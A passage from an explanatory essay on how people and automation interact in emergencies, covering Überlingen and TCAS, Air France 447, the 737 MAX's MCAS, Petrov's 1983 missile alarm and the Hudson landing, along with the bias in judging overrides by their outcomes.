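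Technicians were reorganising the centre's computer systems at the time, which deprived the Zurich controller of several safeguards. The radar screens no longer showed conflict alerts, and nobody had told him. An alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was also off and the backup had a fault, so his seven attempts to call Friedrichshafen failed. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert was working, noticed the danger more than two minutes before impact. They tried to telephone Zurich eleven times but never got through.

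Once he saw the Tupolev descending, the controller thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and TCAS did not send its advisories to the ground. The first picture that clearly showed the Boeing descending appeared eight seconds before the collision. An audible alarm had sounded 32 seconds before impact, but nobody in the room heard it. The BFU doubted that even a controller who had noticed both descents could have worked out a safe instruction in the time left.

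All this is good evidence of excessive workload, but not of fatigue. Although the controller was working a night shift while his colleague slept, he had been at work for only about three and a half hours after 22 hours off, and the BFU does not list fatigue among the causes. The investigators also did not find that a long working day had affected the Boeing's crew. The controller's errors resemble the narrowed attention that experiments have found in people under stress, but we cannot tell from the accident whether stress, distraction or too many tasks caused them.

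The BFU blamed the centre's management for the staffing. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted stronger criticism and asked why managers who knew about the night's work had not kept both controllers at their posts. Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

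### What the Tupolev's crew had learned

The instructor's decision was reasonable under one part of the Tupolev's flight manual. That part described keeping a lookout and carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as "an additional instrument". A table of responses to TCAS listed climbing as a recommendation. But another part of the manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. According to the FAA account, both crews followed the procedures they had learned. That is too generous to the Tupolev's crew, who followed one instruction in their manual and broke another.

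International rules did not settle the matter either. In a mainly technical document, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, discouraged manoeuvres against an advisory, but its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily read as giving the controller priority.

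The crew also had little experience with TCAS. Russia did not require it on domestic flights, and the instructor had made only four flights abroad with it that year. None of the crew had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The BFU thought the instructor might not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice. A pilot who did not know this would see "climb" and "descend" as alternative ways of avoiding the same aircraft, and would not realise that a "climb" advisory meant the other crew had probably just been told to descend.

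The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. When the TCAS "climb" command sounded, they had already accepted his order to descend and begun to follow it, and his second order seemed to confirm it. This sequence fits the laboratory finding that people under acute stress have more trouble changing their approach, though that finding alone cannot explain one crew's decision.

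### Giving TCAS priority

The BFU argued that pilots should always follow a resolution advisory because they have no better basis for a decision. TCAS recalculates the danger every second and coordinates with the other aircraft, while a controller has older information and may not know what advice the crews have received. Always following the controller would also remove the contradiction, but it would make TCAS useless when the controller has made a mistake or acted too late, which is the situation TCAS exists for.

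Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories, as Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) records. ICAO changed its operating procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This leaves them far fewer grounds for an override, but they may still refuse if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, for example because it is close to stalling.

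ICAO had already had a warning from an incident in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flights and told a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then announced "climb", but the captain kept descending towards a DC-10 whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, narrowly missed each other, and about 100 people on the 747 were injured when it swerved.

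Changing the rule did not ensure that pilots obeyed it. In 2007 James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory published an analysis of how pilots responded to "climb" advisories, using radar recordings from the Boston area. Only about one in eight pilots reacted as promptly and strongly as the designers of TCAS had assumed. Most of the others moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and about a quarter of all the pilots moved in the opposite direction. Some of that quarter had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to climb, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of advisories led to a near-collision. But Überlingen showed how little a pilot can judge by eye, at least at night.

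A similar conflict occurred near Bern on 10 June 2011, nine years after Überlingen, when a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew had first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions. This account comes from a summary of the Swiss investigation that the news site The Aviation Herald published and Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

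Pilots have some reason to doubt individual advisories. TCAS has no information about what the other crew intends, so it may issue an advisory about an aircraft that is climbing fast but about to level off 1,000 feet below. Pilots who have had several of these unnecessary advisories may hesitate when the danger is real. Better training can reduce this hesitation, and on some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the avoidance manoeuvre.

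### Too low for advice

TCAS withholds resolution advisories near the ground, where a steep descent could be as dangerous as the other aircraft. Pilots and controllers therefore lose this advice near airports, in some of the busiest airspace. According to the Tupolev's manual, the system stopped issuing resolution advisories below 900 feet in a descent and 1,100 feet in a climb. Traffic advisories continued, but the spoken warnings stopped below 400 feet in a descent and 600 feet in a climb.

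On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter at about 300 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the jet's TCAS had issued a "traffic, traffic" alert 19 seconds before impact. The jet was already too low for a resolution advisory. The helicopter had no TCAS, so the two aircraft could not have received coordinated advice at any height.

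That left people to keep the aircraft apart. A single controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, again a heavy workload. The helicopter's crew said they could see the jet and took responsibility for avoiding it, but it was night, and among the lights of the city and several other aircraft they may have been watching the wrong aircraft. The controller told them to pass behind the jet, but they probably missed part of the instruction because they were transmitting at the same moment. In January 2026 the board put most of the blame on a helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path and on a system that relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

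ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces hand-written rules with a table of advice calculated in advance, which the unit on the aircraft looks up in flight. To produce the table, engineers built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond, and a computer used it to calculate the least risky advice for each of a very large number of situations. ACAS X can also use the satellite-based positions that many aircraft broadcast. In simulations, it reduced both the risk of collision and the number of unnecessary advisories, which should give pilots fewer reasons to ignore it.

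The airliner version still relies on pilots to follow its advice. It also still withholds resolution advisories near the ground, so replacing TCAS with it would not by itself have given the jet's crew in Washington an instruction to climb.

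## Air France 447 and the 737 MAX: crews recovering from failed automation

TCAS advises the pilots, who move the controls themselves, but in three later accidents the automation was moving the controls when a sensor failed. On Air France flight 447, in 2009, the autopilot lost its airspeed data and disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in 2018 and 2019, software kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading. All 574 people on board the three aircraft died.

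### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, the aircraft, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic near the equator at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had just gone to rest. The less experienced of the two copilots left in the cockpit was flying.

Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot needs consistent speed readings, so it disconnected with a loud alarm, and the automatic throttle followed. The flight-control computers also switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the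 aircraft.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot at the controls instead raised it to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. When his colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, he lowered the nose, but not enough.

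A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The copilot applied full power and raised the nose again. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its engines close to full power. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

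The aircraft needed very little control from the crew. The investigators simulated the first 50 seconds and found that if the copilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but kept almost the same height and nose angle. The false speeds lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 on the right. The second copilot may have prolonged them on the right by switching that display to another source just as the original one was about to recover.

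### A stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The continuous stall warning lasted 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was now deep in a stall. The computers triggered the warning based on the angle of attack, but rejected the angle readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, as happened in the stall. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, and it stopped when he raised the nose. At least twice he reacted to a renewed warning by pulling the nose up.

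A pilot who judged by the stall warning alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The BEA thought it was probably too late to regain control by then, so the fault in the warning does not explain why the aircraft stalled. But it made the captain's task harder, because he had missed the start of the emergency and now heard an alarm that kept stopping and starting.

The crew had other reasons to disregard the warning. It had sounded briefly twice in the first ten seconds, when it may have seemed false. Another alarm, for leaving the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous warning began. The copilot may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said he had the impression of speed and tried to extend the airbrakes. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, had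 disappeared and come back, and now indicated a climb.

### Startle, and a handover without information

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up and attention jumps to the source. The reflex passes quickly, but in experiments with sudden loud noises, people sometimes did worse on mental tasks for up to about half a minute afterwards. Surprise is a slower process, in which someone realises that events do not fit what they expected and has to find a new explanation. It can last until they find one. The French investigators use "startle effect" loosely for both.

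Startle could explain the copilot's first sharp pull on the controls. He may also have been trying to correct a drop of about 300 feet in the displayed altitude, which the blocked probes had caused. Startle does not explain well why he kept the nose up for the next 40 seconds, and the investigators could not determine the reason. He may have been absorbed in stopping the aircraft from rolling, or he may have half-consciously begun a climb he had wanted to make before the autopilot disconnected.

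Bainbridge had warned that an operator who takes over at short notice decides on minimal information, and the crew of Air France 447 had even less. Several computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. Both pilots said that they had lost their speed indications, yet neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

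The crew also had little relevant practice. Airliners cruise on autopilot, so pilots hardly ever fly by hand at 35,000 feet, where the normal angle of attack is close to the one that triggers the stall warning. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year, but they knew what was coming, and the exercise produced none of the messages that filled the screen on the night of the accident. The two copilots had never practised the procedure, or hand flying, at high altitude. The crew's stall training had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and there too they knew what was coming.

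### Thirteen crews who kept control

BEA also studied thirteen earlier flights on which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but all the crews kept control. The aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning. In one case the false speeds lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Air France 447.

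None of the thirteen crews carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which tells pilots to switch off the automatic throttle and flight directors and hold a set nose angle and thrust. They kept control because they left the aircraft roughly as it was or descended. The investigators also compared crews' accounts of seventeen similar events, only two of which involved any of the thirteen crews. Some of those crews saw no use for the procedure, and others found it hard to choose a procedure amid so many warnings. The industry had treated the unreliable-airspeed procedure as the safeguard because nothing had gone badly wrong.

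Other pilots have had the same first reaction as the copilot. The investigators separately described a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM on which both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, and the nose rose by 8 degrees. But they pushed the nose down hard each time the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. These cases don't show how often crews lose control, because the investigators could study only flights with enough data.

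### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counteract this. It adjusted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
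2. It took the angle of attack from one of the two sensors on the nose and compared it with a threshold that depended on speed.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
5. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

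When the sensor read correctly, the nose came down, the angle fell below the threshold and MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position. If the sensor always read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after each pilot correction. A pilot who reversed only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would have left the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, the equivalent of one full uncorrected movement. To end the cycle, the crew had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cut-out switches, then adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

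Boeing first planned a limit of 0.6 degrees but raised it when extending MCAS to lower speeds. The pilots' manuals did not describe the system before the first accident.

### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a left-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The stall warning shook the captain's control column for the whole flight, and the left-hand speed and altitude readings disagreed with those on the right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, turned it back on, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew, and they reached Jakarta.

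Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning with the same fault. Over the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew kept reversing it with the switches on the control wheel but never used the cut-out switches. Indonesian investigators found that the captain then passed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

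After that accident the FAA told crews to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a left-hand reading 59 degrees higher than the right-hand one. They discussed the switches after the second nose-down movement and apparently used them. But they had not fully corrected the stabiliser first, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact they seem to have turned the motor back on and briefly raised the nose. MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

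### What Boeing and the FAA had assumed

Before an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer rates each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, which implies extra work for the crew but not the loss of the aircraft. This rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) compares those assumptions with what happened on the three flights.

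| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls. | The first Lion Air crew noticed the cause only after several movements. |
| Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength. | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column. |
| Pilots would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve heavy control forces. | The Ethiopian captain's first correction was only partial, as were the last ones on the second Lion Air flight. |
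| Trained crews would follow the memorised procedure. | One crew did so after several movements, one apparently reversed it, and one never used it. |

FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing had tested the MCAS failure with pilots in a simulator, but only by making the stabiliser move. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots had only one problem to diagnose, with no shaking column and no warnings about speed or altitude. The airline crews faced several problems at once, each with its own checklist.

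The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers reassess their assumptions about such effects, and to develop better ways of testing those assumptions. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. French investigators had made a similar recommendation after Air France 447, asking Europe's regulator to consider a dedicated warning for cases like the blocked probes. That recommendation was closed in February 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate".

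An investigation by the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Certification rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

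Regulators had also rated the loss of all airspeed data on the A330 as major. After the accident, test pilots from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reassessed the failure in an Airbus simulator and kept the rating. Tests by pilots who expect the failure can show that the aircraft is controllable, but they are a poor guide to what a startled crew will do.

### Pilot error or design error?

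There are good reasons to blame the pilots. The Air France 447 crew needed only to keep the aircraft flying roughly as it was, which thirteen other crews had managed. One Lion Air crew stopped MCAS with an existing procedure. When Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS alone for the second MAX accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected in 2022 that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The NTSB had not cleared the pilots in its earlier criticism of Boeing either. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, pointed out in 2019 that it had not analysed their actions.

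But one success shows only that recovery is possible, and to judge whether a design is safe, a manufacturer has to know how many crews will recover. In December 2018, between the two MAX accidents, the FAA estimated that an unmodified fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The implied failure rate of 1 in 100 matches the basic error rate for a diagnosis in SPAR-H, the method from nuclear engineering, before any adjustment for stress or lack of time, so the FAA's figure made almost no allowance for either.

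Design was the more important cause of the MAX accidents, because MCAS created a hazard that grew unless the crew diagnosed it, and engineers could have removed that hazard. It is less clear whether design mattered more in Air France 447. It is reasonable for an autopilot to disconnect when it loses airspeed data, and the aircraft was stable when the crew took over. The crew made a serious error, but the unclear messages, the flight director and the lack of high-altitude training made it harder to correct. BEA concluded that the safety model had failed, since it relied on pilots to stabilise the aircraft before they could find the right procedure.

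### Changes to the aircraft

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as the pilots can counteract with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

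The false readings in the accidents differed from the true ones by about 20 and 59 degrees, so the new software would have shut MCAS off before it moved the stabilizer. From the MAX's return to service to the end of 2024, no fatal accident involved MCAS. That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of readings because faulty sensors are rare.

The changes did not remove the competing alarms. A false reading could still shake the captain's column throughout a flight, and in December 2022 Congress required Boeing to add a way to stop the shaking and an additional, calculated value for the angle of attack. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which sensor is wrong. A third source can show which one is wrong, but even three are not enough if one cause affects them all, as ice probably did on the A330.

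Air France began replacing its pitot probes with a newer model two days before the accident and finished within two weeks after it. EASA then limited the newer model to one of the three positions on each aircraft, so that a weakness in one type would be less likely to affect all three probes.

### Training for the unexpected

Air France added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flying and approaching a stall. Since March 2019 the FAA has required American airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. European rules also require upset training, which teaches pilots to recover when an aircraft is at an extreme angle or close to stalling.

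The evidence for such training comes mostly from simulators. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had practised, including a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as they had practised it, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained one group of pilots with varied, unpredictable failures and another with the same failures in a predictable order. The first group did better in a surprise test. The experiment included only 20 pilots, and nobody has shown how long the benefit lasts or whether it reduces accidents.

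### Are pilots losing their manual skills?

In a European survey of 151 people, described in AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013), 80% thought basic flying skills declined for lack of practice, and 72% agreed that it was hard to regain control when automation reached its limits before disconnecting. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an international working group also found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak in basic hand flying.

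Regulators have had little data to check this. In January 2016, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots fly by hand or monitor automation (*Audit Reports*). Airlines may also lack this information. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, from late 2025, describes a survey of 23 airlines in which 30% admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. That is only about seven airlines, and the survey measured managers' knowledge rather than pilots' skill.

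Regulators still leave much of the decision about manual flying to airlines. In June 2025 EASA revised its bulletin on the subject, which seeks to balance using automation with maintaining skill but is not mandatory. The FAA's 2022 guidance encourages airlines to give pilots more opportunities and freedom to fly by hand. Both regulators are cautious, according to Halldale. Practising with passengers on board adds some risk to an ordinary flight, and the European bulletin recommends that pilots assess the risk when they fly by hand. Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* reports that the pilot Alex Fiorini told an American safety meeting in October 2026 that pilots must know when automation stops helping.

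However, more hand flying may not address the most dangerous weakness. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Hand flying in clear weather with working instruments gives little practice at either skill.

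## The 1983 missile alarm and the Hudson landing: judgement beyond the procedure

Air France 447 and the two MAX accidents show how badly people can do when automation fails. The usual counterexamples are a Soviet officer who dismissed a warning of nuclear attack in 1983 and an airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing both engines. Both men made good decisions, but several other checks stood between the officer's report and a missile launch, and the captain had more help from his procedures and aircraft than in the popular story.

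### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow. The centre ran Oko, a satellite system that monitored American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Its computer reported one missile, then four more.

Petrov's job was to report the alarm to the main missile-warning centre. According to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from the Russian think tank PIR Center, officers at the centre would compare the alarm with data from other sensors and inform the country's leaders only if these confirmed an attack. Petrov telephoned his superiors and said the alarm was false. He could not have kept it from them, because the computer also sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically. The Arms Control Association, however, repeats the popular version,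 in which he refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

He later gave three main reasons. His training had taught him to expect an all-out attack, and he said in an interview quoted by Shipler (2022) that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also did not completely trust the satellite system, which was fairly new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017). Finally, ground radar showed no missiles.

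The empty radar screen was weak evidence of a false alarm at first because, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains, radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes after the satellites did. Petrov put the odds of a false alarm at 50-50. His decision makes sense even at those odds, because dismissing a real attack would have lost his commanders the few minutes before radar revealed it, while confirming a false one would have pushed them towards a nuclear war.

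Most of this rests on Petrov's own recollections, and some details changed between interviews. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two minutes, but Shipler describes five minutes of trying to make sense of the warnings. More importantly, PIR Center found that Petrov said in some interviews that he was not allowed to use information from the operators watching the satellite monitors, and in others that their failure to confirm a launch helped him decide. The operators could have provided a separate check on the computer, though not on the satellite.

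The likely cause of the alarm was sunlight. In a 2000 article on armscontrol.ru, Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol explain that clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite Cosmos 1382 could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and sent far more light to the sensor. Oko's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background light but had not foreseen this alignment. Shipler reports the explanation as the finding of an investigation, but the three researchers called theirs speculation based on their analysis. They supported it by noting that the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite in a different orbit the next year.

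### Did Petrov prevent a war?

At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm before anyone could order a launch. Vasily Lata, a retired general, told PIR Center that the satellite system was still in trial operation and not yet connected to the controls for retaliation. Soviet planners had designed their forces to absorb an attack and then strike back. Under those plans, a warning could at most have led to a preliminary command to prepare the missiles, and the launch would have waited until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

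Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, was less reassured and thought that Soviet leaders told of an attack, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Nobody can rule this out, because frightened leaders may not follow a plan. But a false report from Petrov would have had to pass several rounds of checking while the radar screens stayed empty, so it is unlikely that he alone prevented a war. He did not know that when he made his decision, and he never claimed to have saved the world. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," he said in 2004, as Russia Matters reports.

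Other false alarms suggest that a second kind of sensor matters more than an exceptional officer. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares four false alarms, some American and some Soviet or Russian. In three of them, officers decided not to respond because satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Petrov did not have that check in 1983, because the satellites had raised the alarm.

### Both engines at 2,800 feet

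US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport on 15 January 2009. About two minutes later it hit a flock of Canada geese at roughly 2,800 feet. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine took in at least two geese of about eight pounds each. The certification test for the core of such an engine used a single 2.5-pound bird. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The aircraft landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after hitting the birds, and everyone survived.

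The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, ten seconds after the impact. He then took the controls and asked the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, for the checklist for losing both engines. He told the controller that he was turning back to LaGuardia, but within a minute of the impact he warned that they might end up in the river. He then asked about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey but ruled it out about 35 seconds later.

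Airbus had written the three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time. To restart an engine, the crew were supposed to fly at 300 knots, but after the impact the aircraft never exceeded 214. They were also supposed to wait 30 seconds between some steps. The instructions for landing on water came in the last part and required the crew to prepare the aircraft before it descended through 3,000 feet, almost exactly the greatest height it reached.

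The crew completed about a third of the checklist. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, which could not be restarted because the birds had wrecked parts inside them. The attempt was reasonable because the cockpit instruments did not show the extent of the damage.

Starting the auxiliary power unit was the eleventh step on the checklist, and the crew got no further than the ninth, so Sullenberger would not have started it if he had followed the order. Strictly speaking, he took a prescribed step early rather than improvising. Choosing the river was also less of a break with procedure than it may seem, because the fourth step was to find the best place to land or ditch, and the crew had to judge where that was.

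### Could they have reached an airport?

Investigators tested this in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse. After they had discarded five runs for bad data or malfunctions, these were the results:

| Runway | Delay before turning back | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | None | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia 22 | None | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro 19 | None | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | 35 seconds | 0 of 1 |

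Pilots landed successfully in 8 of 15 runs (53%) when they turned immediately. They knew about the failure beforehand and had nothing to diagnose. The 35-second delay allowed for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened and decide what to do.

One failed run is weak evidence about the effect of a delay. The success rate in the other fifteen is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 75% if we treat the runs as independent. But nearly half of the pilots who turned back at once failed, and a real failure could have killed everyone on board as well as people in a crowded city. Sullenberger told investigators that turning towards LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". The NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of survival, and the results of the immediate turns support this even without the delayed run.

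The river was dangerous too. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet a second, more than three times the rate Airbus had assumed when it certified the A320 for ditching. The impact broke open the rear fuselage and let water in. Pilots in the simulator also descended too steeply in 11 of 12 ditchings, so the flying was not unusually poor. The NTSB attributed the good outcome mostly to fortunate circumstances, including daylight visibility, calm water, an experienced crew and ferries close by. The aircraft also happened to carry rafts that were not required for the flight.

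### What the aircraft contributed

In their normal mode, the A320's flight-control computers limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, so the aircraft cannot stall. They stayed in that mode because Sullenberger had started the auxiliary power unit. The crew of Air France 447 had lost this protection.

Flight 1549 needed the stall protection. Sullenberger believed he was keeping safely above the minimum speed, but in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below it. The NTSB blamed this partly on stress and workload, which had narrowed his attention. In the last 50 feet he pulled the control stick all the way back to soften the landing, and the protection let him do so without risk of a stall.

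The automation also hindered Sullenberger. Near the water, the software weakened his commands, so the nose rose less than it could have without stalling. The ground-proximity system repeatedly announced "pull up", although the crew was landing intentionally. Its alerts took priority over the spoken low-speed warning, so he probably never heard the only warning that would have helped him.

### Why these decisions worked

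Both men could see that the situation did not match the one they had trained for. Five missiles were too few for the attack Petrov expected, and Flight 1549 was too low and slow for the restart procedure. A mismatch is not always so easy to recognise. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) describes a crew that lost hydraulic power while taxiing and used a checklist designed only for flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway.

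Sticking to a procedure for too long can be just as dangerous. When fire broke out on Swissair flight 111 in 1998, the crew tried to use a checklist that would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire. The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, and wanted checklist design guidelines to consider where pilots can skip steps that no longer apply. A rule such as "below 3,000 feet, go to step 27" would leave the next crew with less to improvise.

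Someone who recognises the mismatch still has to decide what to do instead. Sullenberger had almost 20,000 hours of flying, about 4,800 of them on the A320, and he could see the river, his height and his speed. No airline that the NTSB contacted trained its A320 pilots for a double engine failure at low altitude, so he drew on general skill in judging a descent. This is a good example of the recognition-primed decisions that Klein found among fire commanders. Skiles had only 37 hours on the A320, but his recent training helped him find the checklist at once.

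Petrov's experience was less useful, because nobody had ever seen the start of a nuclear war and he could not have learned from feedback what one looked like. He concluded correctly that the alarm was false by reasoning from what he knew of American plans and the weaknesses of his equipment. That reasoning deserves more credit than his "funny feeling".

Independent evidence helps only if it is better than the system's own. The instructor on the Tupolev over Überlingen also had a second source, the controller, but the controller's information was older than the TCAS data.

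### The overrides nobody celebrates

People usually describe Überlingen as a case of human error and the Hudson landing as a case of human judgement, although in both someone had to decide what to do under severe time pressure. If we classify cases by their outcomes, judgement will look better than it is. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov believed any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, his decision is a poor guide to what people in his post would normally have done.

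The bias can be large. Let *s* be the true success rate of overrides, *a* the share of successes that become known as good judgement, and *b* the share of failures that people remember as overrides rather than as simple mistakes. The success rate among remembered overrides is then

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 overrides succeed, and that people remember half of the successes but only one in twenty of the failures. They will remember 150 successes and 35 failures, so the success rate will seem to be 81% instead of 30%. If the true rate were 10%, it would seem to be 53%.

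No nuclear attack has ever followed a warning, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have a perfect record. Petrov's success therefore does not show whether he would have recognised a real attack.

Accident reports are biased in the other direction, because investigators study flights that went wrong. Many overrides appear in neither kind of record. Most of the pilots near Boston who moved against a TCAS advisory presumably landed safely, and nobody counted their decisions as good or bad judgement.

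### What it would take to measure improvisation

Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, reported that crews handled over 86% of "textbook" emergencies (those with a good checklist) well, but only about 7% of the others. The percentages match the counts in Burian and Barshi's earlier study of 107 voluntary pilot reports. Crews in that study handled 25 emergencies well, including 19 of the 22 textbook ones, which leaves 6 of the other 85.

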